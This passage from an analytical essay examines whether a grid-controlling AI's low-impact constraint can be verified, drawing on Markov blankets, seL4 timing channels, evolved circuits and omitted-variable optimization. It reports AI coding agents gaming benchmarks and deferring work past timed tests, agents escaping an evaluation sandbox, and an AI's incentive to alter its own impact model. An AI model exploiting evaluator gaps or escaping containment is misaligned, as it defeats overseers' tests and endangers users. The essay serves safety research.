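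Critch devised these measures for living systems, from cells to humanity, whose boundaries he wants AI to respect. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language summary of his post, equates a boundary violation with infiltration across a person's blanket. It concedes that real blankets leak, since viruses get in and brain waves get out. A commenter there doubts that closing the side channels helps much when an attacker can use the main one. This is partly right for the grid, because mediation alone would let the AI triple the price of power. The limit on modeled deviation has to deal with that.

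### What 0.02 nats permits

By Pinsker's inequality, if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions is D nats, no event's probability differs between them by more than √(D/2). Mutual information is an average of such divergences, each comparing the distribution of outcomes under one choice with the distribution averaged over all choices. A leak of 0.02 nats therefore allows an average shift in an event's probability of up to √0.01, or 0.1.

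The bound is nearly exact in some cases. Suppose the AI is on half the time and off the other half. With power, prices and everything else outside held equal, a hospital runs out of beds in 60 percent of the hours with the AI and 40 percent of those without it. The leak is then 0.0201 nats. The designers care about the difference between on and off, which is 20 percentage points, twice the distance of each figure from the 50 percent average.

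If the AI is almost always on, a leak of the same size can hide a much larger effect. Suppose the AI is on in 99 percent of hours, and the hospital runs out of beds in 80 percent of those hours and never when the AI is off. The leak is then only 0.016 nats, because someone who already expects the AI to be on learns little by having it confirmed. A small leak measured on a system that is rarely switched off is therefore weak evidence of how much the AI changes.

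Pinsker's inequality overstates how much the probability of a rare event can rise. At a divergence of 0.02 nats, it allows a one-in-a-million event to become 10 percent likely, but the true maximum is about 0.3 percent, which is still almost 3,000 times the original probability. Designers relying on the inequality alone would need a divergence below 2 × 10⁻¹² nats to conclude that no probability shifts by more than one in a million, the figure in the earlier certificate.

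None of these numbers limits how bad an event can be, so a bound in nats needs a separate argument about the worst that can happen. A shift of 0.1 in the probability of a late appointment and a shift of 0.1 in the probability of a thousand deaths can have the same size in nats. If no outcome can do more than some amount M of harm, a shift of 0.1 changes the expected harm by at most 0.1 × M. If no such M is known, no leak above zero, however small, limits the expected harm.

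### What a local model has to remember

Researchers on planning face a related boundary problem when they ask how an agent can plan well with a small model of its own surroundings while the rest of the world keeps affecting those surroundings. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019) address this in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* with a method they call influence-based abstraction. In one of their examples, a Mars rover moves more reliably when a satellite sends it a route. Whether a route is sent depends on the satellite's battery, which the rover does not model. The rover only needs the probability that a route will arrive next, and its only evidence is whether and when one has arrived so far.

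In general, they call an unmodeled variable (or another agent's action) an influence source if it directly affects a modeled one. A d-separating set D is a selection of past local variables and actions which, once known, makes the rest of the agent's local history useless for predicting the sources. The influence is the probability distribution I(u | D) of the sources u given that record. The agent then predicts an affected variable x by averaging over the sources:

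p(x′ | x, a, D) = Σᵤ p(x′ | x, a, u) · I(u | D)

Oliehoek and colleagues prove that the best policy found by planning with this local model is as good as the best policy from the full model. They assume that the full model is known, the other agents follow fixed policies, and the agent's rewards depend only on local variables.

D has to contain a history because the outside world can respond to past values as well as present ones. Take a factory that keeps three hours of stock and is too small to affect the price of power. When power is expensive, it shuts down and sells from stock. When the stock runs out, it restarts at any price, and one cheap hour refills the stock. Suppose the price is high at 4 pm. The factory draws 50 megawatts if the price has been high since 1 pm, but nothing if the price was low at 3 pm. In the graph, the chain from the 1 pm price through the stock to the 4 pm demand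 doesn't pass through the 4 pm price, so knowing that price doesn't block the chain, but knowing every hourly price does. Here the number of expensive hours in a row is a sufficient summary of the history. A similar summary works for the rover, which only needs to store when a route arrived, because the route stays available once the satellite has sent it.

Critch's definition can do without history only because it takes the present state of the environment, including the factory's stock, as known. A record of the boundary can replace knowledge of the outside, but that record may be enormous. If the hourly price has ten levels, a single day has 10²⁴ possible price histories.

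The record must also cover sources that several variables share. Suppose cold weather can push demand to its limit in two districts, with a 1 percent chance in each. Multiplying gives a one in 10,000 chance that both reach their limits, but if the same cold spell affects both, the chance could be as high as one in 100. Oliehoek and colleagues therefore predict such variables jointly unless their sources are independent given D.

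This theory covers only incoming influence. A footnote mentions the agent's outgoing influence on others but sets it aside as irrelevant to computing the agent's best response. Outgoing influence is all that a low-impact constraint is meant to limit. A lossless local model of the grid would support the fidelity premise, because it would predict demand correctly without modeling factories in detail. To support the mediation premise, designers would need a local model of each hospital and factory that treats the grid as external and lists every source of influence. The hospital's list would include exhaust only if somebody had thought of it.

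An estimate Î usually has to stand in for the exact influence I. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, bound the resulting loss in the agent's total reward:

loss ≤ 2h²|R| · max ‖I − Î‖₁ ≤ 2h²|R| · max √(2 · KL(I ‖ Î))

Here h is the number of steps and |R| is the largest reward or penalty that a single step can bring. The norm ‖I − Î‖₁ sums the absolute differences in probability, so it equals twice the largest difference for any one event, and the maximum is over every possible record D. The right-hand side again follows from Pinsker's inequality, and |R| serves as M, the cap on harm that the planner has to supply.

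No policy can lose more than 2h|R| in total, so the bound is uninformative once the error reaches 1/h. That threshold is about 0.04 for a day of hourly steps and about 0.0001 for a year of them. A divergence of 0.02 nats permits an error of up to 0.2, five times the threshold for a day.

Congeduti and colleagues tested how well prediction error tracks the actual loss on three small problems: the rover, a network of four traffic intersections, and two firefighters guarding three houses. They trained a neural network to predict the influence, using data from an agent that acted at random. As the average prediction error fell, the resulting policies improved, so the average is a useful guide. But their bound depends on the largest error on any record, which they acknowledge nobody can compute for large problems. An average also understates the error for an AI that optimizes, as it does with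 the model error δ.

### Influence that fades with distance

Even when unmodeled variables carry some influence, that influence may shrink with distance. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, study networks such as traffic systems, in which each agent directly affects only its neighbors. They use what later papers call the exponential decay property. Let Qᵢ be the total future reward that agent i can expect, given the present states and actions of all agents. The property holds with constants c and ρ, where ρ is below 1, if changing the states and actions of agents more than k links away from agent i changes Qᵢ by at most c·ρᵏ⁺¹. Leaving those agents out of the model then causes an error in Qᵢ of at most that amount.

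The decay property needs few other assumptions if the planner discounts the future, giving each step's reward γ times the weight of the previous step's. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) proves that the property then holds with ρ = γ and c = r̄/(1 − γ), provided that agents respond only to their neighbors and no single reward exceeds r̄. Influence travels one link per step, so the effects of a distant change arrive late and are heavily discounted. This does not help a safety case, where a death next year is as bad as a death today. The decay can also be very slow. With γ = 0.99, the bound falls to the size of a single step's reward only after about 460 links, while a national electricity price connects every power station to every factory in two.

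Without discounting, influence itself has to weaken as it spreads, and Dobrushin's condition is one way to guarantee this. Let the strength of agent j's influence on agent i be the largest shift in probability that a change in j can cause in i's next state. If, for every i, these strengths sum to at most ρ < 1 over all j, including i itself, a disturbance weakens at every step. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) derives exponential decay from a bound on interactions of this kind, and *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) gives the constant as c = r̄/(1 − ρ). Suppose a region's next state depends with strength 0.3 on its own present state and 0.1 on each of two neighbors. Then ρ is 0.5, and anything that happens more than ten links away has an effect of at most a thousandth of r̄. With strengths of 0.6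 and 0.25, the sum is 1.1, so the condition does not guarantee decay.

Each of these bounds covers one agent. If every region has four neighbors, the number of regions can triple with each further link. At ρ = 0.5, the bound on each region halves per link, so their combined bound grows by half. The combined bound stays finite only if ρ is below one third. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026) has the same limit, and assumes without proof the faster decay needed beyond it.

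Influence can fade even when Dobrushin's condition fails. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose next state copies another agent's last action. The condition assigns this link the maximum strength because it considers every action the other agent could take. But if the other agent's policy mostly ignores its own state, a disturbance to that state hardly spreads. The paper includes the policy in its test, which suits a designer who controls the policy. For an AI whose choices nobody can vouch for, the test should consider the worst case over actions.

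Influence can also grow with distance. *Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions* (2025) uses simulations to link long-range effects to the spectral radius of an averaged version of the network, the same kind of growth factor that determined whether eleven grid AIs were stable together. The 2020 paper on average reward tested randomly generated networks and found that decay is widespread, but random networks are not built around a shared price.

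### Whether a blanket can be a real boundary

*Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Demski, 2023) presents an argument credited to Sam Eisenstat. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of nodes in a graph. If the nodes stand for places and times, a blanket can enclose something that sits still or moves predictably. But an animal that turns left or right depending on what it sees will occupy different nodes in different cases, so no single set encloses the animal and nothing else in every case. Learning which way it went does not help, because a blanket is a property of the whole probability distribution, before any values are known. A modeler could add a node that represents the animal wherever it goes, but she would have to identify the animal before drawing the blanket.

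John Wentworth replied that a blanket need not be a set of nodes. It can be any random variable that makes the inside and the outside independent, such as the temperature of the animal's skin, wherever the skin is. Demski agreed and marked the post as no longer endorsed, saying he had needlessly assumed that blankets must fit neatly onto a causal model. But he added that a variable defined this freely may have no place in a causal graph, and that it is hard to see how to recover the distinction between input and output that Critch wanted.

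The grid has moving parts too, such as a mobile dialysis unit that plugs in wherever patients need it. The power delivered to the unit's current location is a valid random variable, and Wentworth's reply is enough to make screening off meaningful for it. But the mediation premise is about what the AI causes, and the verifier can limit this variable only if the world model tracks the unit.

Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, object that the intuition behind blankets comes from graphs without loops or time. They argue that living systems are full of feedback, which couples inside and outside so tightly that blankets become "highly unusual". The same problem arises with the factory once it is large enough to affect the price. Each hour's price then depends on both the AI's settings and the factory's demand, so it is a collider.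 If the price is higher than the settings alone would explain, the factory's demand must be high. Someone who knows every past price can therefore still learn about the factory from the AI's settings, although no arrow directly connects them.

So feedback usually destroys screening off. It leaves mediation intact, because if someone held the price at a chosen value, the settings would have no further effect on the factory. Critch's exfiltration can still be zero, since it is calculated given the factory's present state and covers only the next step. This favors stating the premise causally, although causal claims are harder to check against records of normal operation.

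Bruineberg and his co-authors make a more basic objection. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which belong to a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be physical boundaries. The neuroscientist Karl Friston simulated a soup of particles interacting through Newtonian and electrochemical forces, and found a Markov blanket that looked like a cell membrane around a core. He found it in a graph of the soup that included only the electrochemical links. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that he gave no reason for ignoring the Newtonian forces. He also had to decide which particles were the inside, by taking the eight most densely connected, before he could find a blanket. The blanket was a correct result about the graph, but treating it as a membrane required further premises.

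Some philosophers accept much of this and still find blankets useful. Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, argues that the boundary of a living thing is neither unique nor fixed, and welcomes this because he thinks minds extend into their surroundings. Nave (2022) goes further in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, arguing that organisms constantly destroy and rebuild their boundaries and so have no stable blankets.

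Clark's and Nave's points are less of a problem for the electrical part of the boundary than for a cell's, because engineers can keep a meter in the same place for decades. The objection about the soup still applies in full. An engineer who includes electrical and commercial links in the grid's graph but leaves out exhaust has made the same choice as Friston, who left out Newtonian forces, and the verifier will find a blanket in her graph just as he found one in his.

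## Systems whose influence escaped the modeled variables

Computer security researchers have worked on a version of the mediation premise for decades. When two customers share a machine, its operating system should let one affect the other only through channels that the owner permits. Researchers can write down that requirement, prove that the code meets it, and then test a real machine for any influence through other channels.

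### What a kernel proof left out

The seL4 microkernel is the small core of an operating system, which manages memory and passes messages for the programs above it. *seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) proves that the kernel can stop groups of programs, called partitions, from learning each other's secrets. The proof applies to the 8,830 lines of C that implement the kernel, and a computer checked every step. It assumes that all programs are malicious and cooperate, and that the attacker knows the whole system's code.

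Murray and colleagues' model contains memory, processor registers and a coarse clock tick, but not how long each operation takes. Programs on one processor share caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data, so one partition's activity can change how quickly the next one runs. A partition can also overrun its time slice by calling the kernel just before a switch. Information can leave a partition by either route without contradicting the theorem. Murray and colleagues stated that they had excluded timing channels, and argued that nobody can fully prevent them on modern commodity hardware.

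Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014), in *The Last Mile*, measured two timing channels on the verified seL4 kernel, using 2,000 hours of observations. The standard defenses worked very well on processors a couple of generations old but less well on newer ones, which also had new channels. The kernel's proof remained valid, but the leaks it did not cover had changed with the hardware. *Time Protection* (2018) proposes that operating systems separate programs' effects on timing, as they already separate their memory. Verifying this is slow, and Sison's talk *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* dates from June 2026, thirteen years after the original proof.

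Murray and colleagues also describe how a gap between the model and the hardware could go unnoticed. Engineers might move the kernel to a new processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads, and forget to have it clear them when switching partitions. One partition could then leave a message there for the next, and the proof might still succeed because the kernel's model doesn't contain those registers. A grid operator could create a similar gap by giving the AI a new way to message factories without adding it to the world model.

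Working through the proof revealed side routes within the model, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last permission to use it disappears, so a partition that gives up its own permission can find out whether another partition still holds one. The team closed this route with a rule about how owners must set up the system.

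Other routes appeared where the specification allowed the kernel any of several results. The C code chose among them using internal data that the specification didn't describe. Murray and colleagues treated every such choice as a possible leak if programs could see its result, since a kernel could base the choice on a secret. They spent about 23 of the project's 51 person-months making the specification more exact.

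World models that return sets are deliberately vague in the same way. For example, a model may allow a range of demand without stating what determines it. A verifier that compares two runs at equal demand assumes that the AI does not affect demand. If the AI's messages to factories do affect it, the comparison misses that influence, even though the model includes every value demand can take. The seL4 team could remove the vagueness because they had the kernel's source code, but nobody has the equivalent for a region's demand.

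### Faults below and beside the proof

The seL4 proof also assumes that the hardware matches its model, in which a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. *RowHammer* (Mutlu and Kim, 2019) reviews the evidence that real memory chips can break this rule. Manufacturers have packed cells so closely that repeatedly accessing one row can disturb the charge in neighboring rows and flip bits there. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, Yoongu Kim, Mutlu and colleagues (2014) induced such errors in 110 of the 129 modules they tested.

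Later researchers showed that a program could use the effect to take control of a machine. The isolation would fail even if every line of a verified kernel were correct, because the influence passes through electrical coupling, which the model omits. The omitted variable is at a lower physical level than the modeled ones. The equivalent in a grid would be the AI changing a setting correctly while the equipment that makes the change disturbs something nearby.

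In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues looked for places where such assumptions fail in practice. A distributed system is a set of programs on several machines that must act together, for example to keep copies of the same data. Fonseca and colleagues read and tested the code of three such systems with machine-checked proofs (IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi) and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients, and some invalidated the guarantees that had been proved.

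Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified research systems, but none in the verified protocols. The bugs came from false assumptions about a small part of the surrounding code and tools, mostly where verified components met unverified ones, such as the code that passes messages to the operating system. This is good evidence that the proofs ruled out the errors they were meant to rule out, and equally good evidence that the people who wrote them misjudged the adjacent code. Three systems are too small a sample to give a failure rate for other projects, but the result suggests where to look first. For the grid, the likely places are the software that turns the AI's decisions into commands for substations, and the software that turns meter readings into the model's variables. Fonseca and colleagues also built a toolkit for testing the points where verified and unverified components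 meet, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

### Circuits that used the physics around them

Nobody designed the seL4 timing channels or the memory faults to be useful, but a search process can benefit from an influence the model omits. Engineers saw this in the 1990s when they used simulated evolution to design electronic circuits.

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit evolved to tell a low tone from a high one. Thompson limited the circuit to 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip, whose cells and connections software can rearrange. A program generated random configurations, tried each on the real chip, kept the better ones, and varied them over several thousand generations. Thompson omitted the clock signal that usually keeps a digital circuit in step, so that evolution could use any physical behavior of the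 silicon.

The final circuit did the task almost perfectly. Some of its cells had no wired path by which they could affect the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. Under the usual model of such a chip, cells influence each other only through programmed wires, so an engineer could have deleted those cells without affecting the output. The circuit was also reliable only within about the range of temperatures it had experienced while evolving.

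Bird and Layzell (2002) report a similar case in *The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces its own regular signal. One evolved circuit instead acted as a radio, using tracks on the circuit board as an antenna to pick up signals from nearby computers. It passed the test because the test measured the signal and not its source, but in a room without computers it would have had nothing to reproduce.

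### Why search finds the omissions

With the same world model, searching for the cheapest grid schedule can greatly raise the chance of picking one that relies on an effect the model omits. Suppose one schedule in 1,000 saves money through such an effect, for example by running the diesel plant beside the city. An operator who picks a schedule without regard to cost has a 0.1 percent chance of picking one of these. If these schedules look cheaper than all others, and the AI takes the cheapest of 10,000 random schedules, it will pick one whenever the sample contains any. The chance of that is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 99.995 percent.

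The effect depends on the omission saving money. If diesel schedules cost the same as others, the AI would pick them about as often as a random choice would, and testing typical schedules would give a fair idea of the risk. So an engineer who can't list every omitted effect can still ask which ones would save money if left uncounted.

Searching for the best schedule also weakens the fidelity premise. Suppose 10,000 schedules are actually equally good, and the model's errors about them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 percent. The schedule that looks best is the one the model overrates most, by about 3.9 percent on average. A tester who sampled schedules at random would still find the model unbiased.

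The continuity premise is weakened in the same way, because an AI that is allowed to leave a region slightly short of power will put the shortage wherever that is cheapest, which may not be the most robust place.

Optimization can also cause a model to omit a variable. Many learned world models keep only the information that helps predict reward or choose actions for the task. Wang and colleagues distinguish a state that is sufficient for the task from one that is sufficient for safety. Two situations can have the same predicted reward but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. A model trained to predict the cost of running a grid need not represent air quality, because that cost doesn't include a charge for exhaust.

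### A shared budget as a route around the boundary

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about what happens to omitted variables when an AI optimizes the others. A person cares about L attributes of the world and gives a machine a goal that mentions only J of them, with J smaller than L. The assumptions are these:

- The person's utility U is continuous and increases with every attribute.
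- The machine can reach only states s with C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also increases with every attribute. C therefore works like a single budget that all the attributes draw on.
- Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ, below which it cannot fall.
- The machine's goal is continuous and increases with each of the J attributes it mentions, and the machine pursues it as far as the budget allows.

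If the state of the world settles under these conditions, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly, spend the freed budget on a mentioned attribute, and raise its score, so it would not have finished optimizing.

Ending at the floor may not be a disaster, but a further theorem gives conditions under which it is. Suppose that for every utility level u, however low, the set of affordable states worth at least u to the person is compact. This roughly means that going far enough in any direction makes the world either unaffordable or worse than u. Then, if the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough, optimization eventually pushes the person's utility below u. The proof starts from the state that scores best on the machine's goal among those worth at least u to the person, and repeats the exchange. Lowering the omitted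 attribute frees resources for a higher score, so the machine's best scores lie only in states worth less than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that the guarantee of arbitrarily large loss fails if the set is not compact for some u.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose each attribute starts at 5 (an invented value) and cannot fall below zero, so total utility starts at 20. If the system maximizes only the sum of revenue and quality, each rises to about 7.07 and the other two attributes fall to zero. The sum being maximized rises from 10 to 14.1, while total utility falls from 20 to 14.1. The loss is modest because the floor is zero. The unlimited losses in the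 theorem require floors far below the starting point.

For the grid, the important assumption is that the mentioned and omitted attributes share a single budget. If they had separate budgets, lowering an omitted attribute would free nothing the machine could use, and the argument would fail at its first exchange. The mediation premise would need roughly this separation, but much of what hospitals and factories use also serves the grid.

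Suppose the grid company also services the backup generators of local hospitals, and each week its maintenance crews spend 60 hours on the grid's own equipment and 40 on the hospitals' generators. The AI finds that it can save fuel by starting and stopping power stations more often. This wears out the equipment, and grid repairs now take 85 of the 100 hours. Power and prices stay within 1 percent of the baseline, but the hospitals get 15 hours of service instead of 40. In the causal graph, crew time is a node with an arrow from the AI's settings and an arrow to hospital outcomes. An engineer tracing how the AI sends signals or power to a hospital would miss this path, because the AI affects the hospital only by using up crew time the hospital needs.

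A low-impact constraint can make this worse. Suppose the AI could save £100,000 a week by shifting prices, or £60,000 by starting and stopping power stations more often, but lacks the batteries to do both. Without a constraint, it shifts prices. If price changes are limited to 1 percent, it can't follow that plan, so it starts and stops power stations more often, which uses up the crews. The bound L + K(ε + 2δ) still holds, since the leak L already covers the worst action available, but lowering ε has increased the actual harm by the unmodeled route.

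One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is for the machine to somehow keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. If it does, a suitably chosen goal over the other attributes equals the person's true utility, so any gain in one is a gain in the other. They cite Armstrong and Levinstein's work on low impact as early research in this direction, but say that avoiding effects on a "presumably large and unknown set of attributes" is difficult. A constraint on power and prices does not by itself keep the omitted attributes fixed.

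Their other remedy lets the person replace the machine's goal at regular intervals. If the machine may behave in the worst possible way between updates, the best the person can do is switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how fast people react. The person then gives it the J attributes that matter most at the margin, and updates the list as the world changes. In their model the person sees the full state of the world before each update, which for the grid would include the hospitals' generators.

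Their result covers where optimization ends, but not how far the machine can go before utility starts to fall. In their recommendation example, utility rises at first. A grid AI with little room to change anything might never reach the point where utility falls.

Later work shows that the problem remains even without a shared budget. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy for the true reward unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that if the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only when either it or the true reward is constant. Their theorem shows only that some improvement in the proxy does harm, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that continued optimization must. Limiting which policies an AI may use can make a proxy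 safe, but the limit has to exclude the policies that exploit omissions.

### A store that kept none of its values

Evolved circuits and recommendation systems are simple optimizers compared with current AI agents that write software. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) used such agents to write key-value stores, programs that store a value under a key and return it when given the key. The agents proposed a design, wrote the code, tested it for correctness and speed, and revised it. In one run, after about twelve rounds without progress, the speed jumped roughly sixfold.

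A reviewer surprised by the gain read the code. The benchmark used a fixed formula to compute each test value from its key and a small number called a seed. The agent had written a store that kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value whenever a test read it. The returned bytes were always right, so the store passed the correctness checks.

In terms of the low-impact constraint, the modeled variables were the bytes returned to the tests, and these were identical to what a store that really kept the data would have returned. A real customer would still have lost everything, because no formula generates customers' data. Testing at normal power levels missed the misleading supply report in the same way, but here the agent had been searching for speed and found the one gap in the tests.

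In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use this case to distinguish two gaps. A developer or agent revises a program P until E(P, R, M) = pass, where the evaluator E checks P against written requirements R and a model M of the environment. The requirement gap is the difference between R and what people actually want. The model gap is the difference between M and the real world, and Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that it is closed. In the store, the requirements did not include keeping the customer's data, and the model of the environment used predictable values in place of arbitrary ones.

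Krentsel and colleagues recommend both fixing the benchmark and adding the missing requirement, since doing one would not do the other. The benchmark probably mattered more here. With unpredictable values, the shortcut would have failed the existing test even without a written requirement, whereas a written requirement would have changed nothing until somebody thought of a test for it. Liu and colleagues recommend values that contain randomness hidden from the agent, along with tests that restart the program or limit its memory.

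Their other cases look much like the shared budget in the theorem. They gave an agent a memory limit of 8 gigabytes, and it designed an index that used all of it, leaving nothing for incoming requests or the operating system. The program ran out of memory within 30 seconds. When they added a field for spare memory to the specification, the same agent left about 15 percent free. In another run, a coding agent working without their auditing step postponed part of the work until after the timed portion of the test, which made the program look faster.

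Krentsel and colleagues reserve the term reward hacking for cases where the search selects a program because it benefits from a gap. If a program contains a race, an error that appears only when two operations overlap in an unlucky order, and the tests miss it by chance, that is an ordinary bug. If an agent removes the locks that prevent the race because the program then runs faster, and the tests don't include the workload that would expose it, the agent has exploited the omission. This requires no deception or intent, because the agent learns more about what the evaluator rewards from each test result. Human programmers could take the same shortcuts, but they usually know that a data store must keep its data, and they try far fewer versions.

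The model of the environment can be wrong about the agent's containment as well as its data. Krentsel and colleagues report that in July 2026, AI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped an environment the evaluators had assumed was isolated and reached another company's production systems.

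## The premise that small changes have small effects

Even if the designers close every side route, so that the leak L is zero, the bound on outside change still depends on the gain K. The continuity premise requires K to be finite and small enough for the bound to be useful. The verifier cannot prove this, because K describes hospitals and factories, which the world model leaves out.

### Two forms of continuity

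Let W(b) be the state of the wider world when the boundary variables have the values b and everything else stays fixed. W is Lipschitz continuous with constant K if, for every pair of values b and b′,

|W(b) − W(b′)| ≤ K × |b − b′|.

Some responses are continuous but break this rule. In the textbook case of a long power line with no resistance and a purely resistive load, the line has a maximum power it can deliver. When the load is 1 percent below that maximum, the voltage at the customer's end is higher than at the maximum by about 5 percent of the sending voltage. When the load is 0.01 percent below, the difference is about 0.5 percent. Making the gap in load 100 times smaller makes the gap in voltage only 10 times smaller. The voltage change per unit of load therefore grows without limit near the maximum, and no K is large enough.

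A weaker condition covers this case. A modulus of continuity is a function ω that shrinks to zero as its argument does and satisfies

|W(b) − W(b′)| ≤ ω(|b − b′|).

Lipschitz continuity is the special case ω(d) = K × d. Near the line's maximum, ω(d) is about half the square root of d. The bound on outside change becomes L + ω(ε + 2δ). It still shrinks as the designers tighten the constraint, but slowly. Cutting a boundary change of 0.04 to 0.01 lowers the bound from 0.1 to 0.05, while a Lipschitz bound would fall by a factor of four.

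### Small by which distance

Both conditions depend on how the designers measure distance. Switching from gigawatts to megawatts makes no difference, because the boundary change becomes 1,000 times larger and K becomes 1,000 times smaller. Changing the relative weight of different variables does matter. In the earlier example, a hospital loses its whole supply of 5 megawatts, a thousandth of the region's demand. If closing the hospital counts as an outside change of 1, the gain is at least 1,000 when the loss is measured as a share of the region's demand. When the loss is measured as a share of the hospital's own supply, a gain of 1 is enough.

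A designer can make any response continuous by choosing how to define distance. If the distance between two boundary states is defined as the size of the difference they make outside, K is exactly 1 for every hospital, factory and government. But the verifier would need a model of the wider world to compute that distance. Every choice of distance therefore includes a claim about which changes matter.

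Naiff and Goel give an example of a badly chosen impact measure. An AI realizes that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If it measures impact by the mass displaced, killing every human counts as trivial by comparison. They conclude that a useful measure has to draw on what people care about. They expect this to be easier than specifying people's values in full, because people who disagree about whether an act is good often agree that it is a big change. To be cautious, designers could also use the largest impact given by any of several people's measures.

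For the grid, that would mean measuring change as the largest fractional change in any region's or hospital's supply. The missing 5 megawatts would then count as a 100 percent change, and a limit of 1 percent would forbid it. But the world model would have to include every hospital's supply, and the constraint would protect only the customers on the list.

Armstrong and Levinstein consider avoiding such choices by comparing general features, such as means and variances, of the two distributions over futures. These features also depend on a distance between worlds, so ideally they would be similar under many natural distances. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an AI might produce a distribution that is formally similar to the baseline but in practice describes a world optimized for the AI's own goal.

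### Lines that trip, and an AI that jumps

Suppose a relay disconnects a line when its flow exceeds 1,000 megawatts. Human operators would have run the line at 999 megawatts, and the AI runs it at 1,001. The line trips, its flow moves to neighboring lines, and some of those may trip too. If the two flows had been 999.9 and 1,000.1, the boundary change would have been one-tenth as large and the effect the same. The effect does not shrink with the change, so no K is large enough and no modulus works.

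Designers can handle a known threshold by requiring every flow to stay at least 5 percent below its rating, both with and without the AI, so that neither run comes near the jump. Continuity then has to hold only within the range that the grid uses. It is harder to handle thresholds outside the model, such as the voltage at which a ventilator switches to its battery or the price at which a bakery closes.

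Some of these jumps smooth out over large numbers. Suppose each of 1,000 firms closes when the price of power passes its own threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly over a range equal to half the present price. A price rise of 1 percent then closes about 20 firms, and a rise of 0.1 percent closes about two. Total output responds smoothly even though each firm closes abruptly. The effect on each firm that closes is still large, and the smoothing fails if many firms share a threshold, for instance because they signed the same standard contract.

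A small change can also cause a large jump in what the AI chooses to do. In the penalty version of low impact, the AI maximizes its task reward minus μ times its impact. Designers might start with μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it step by step until the AI becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million steps could have no effect and the next could take the AI straight to dangerous behavior.

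Suppose an AI scores each plan as its reward minus μ times its impact. Doing nothing scores 0, a modest plan with a reward of 1 and an impact of 1 scores 1 − μ, and a drastic plan with a reward of 10 and an impact of 5 scores 10 − 5μ. When μ falls below 2, the AI switches from doing nothing to the drastic plan. It never chooses the modest plan, which scores lower than the drastic one at every μ below 2. A hard limit on impact works better here, because any limit from 1 up to just under 5 makes the modest plan the AI's best option. But the designers still have to know what level of impact is dangerous. Naiff and Goel point out that people may misjudge this, since the AI may foresee long-term effects that they do not.

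### Chaos, and what anyone could have predicted

Chaotic systems are usually continuous over any fixed period, but their gain grows so fast that the bound soon becomes useless. One example is a system that doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and drops any whole part. Its carry-over factor is 2, so two starting numbers that differ by one millionth differ by about half the range after 19 steps.

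The weather behaves somewhat like this. Naiff and Goel describe how lifting a finger can eventually change the weather, which delays a conception by a few seconds, so that a genetically different person is born. If designers compared the worlds with and without an action scenario by scenario, every action would count as high-impact over decades. Naiff and Goel propose counting only effects that can be predicted to some extent.

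Armstrong and Levinstein give the same answer to their example of a breakfast that swings an election. They ask which changes one could predict from knowing that the AI is on. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a single vote decides the election, and a 1 in 10 chance that serving a voter apricots instead of biscuits changes their vote. If these chances are independent, the breakfast changes Alice's chance of winning by at most 1 in 100,000, even though in a few scenarios it changes who governs.

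They add that an AI's limited foresight makes this approach easier. If it cannot predict an event precisely, the event's probability with the AI on is likely to be close to its probability with the AI off. This helps to separate accidental effects from deliberate ones. By the same reasoning, better foresight enlarges the difference between the two probabilities. An AI with perfect polling might know that the election is tied and that apricots will change the voter's mind. Serving them then raises Alice's chance of winning from 0 to 1 by the AI's own estimate.

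The size of an effect depends on whose predictions the designers use. Naiff and Goel note that if the designers use the AI's own model, the AI has an incentive to change that model until its effects look small. In a verified system, people write the model, which removes this incentive, but the AI may know things that the model treats as random.

### How noise restores continuity

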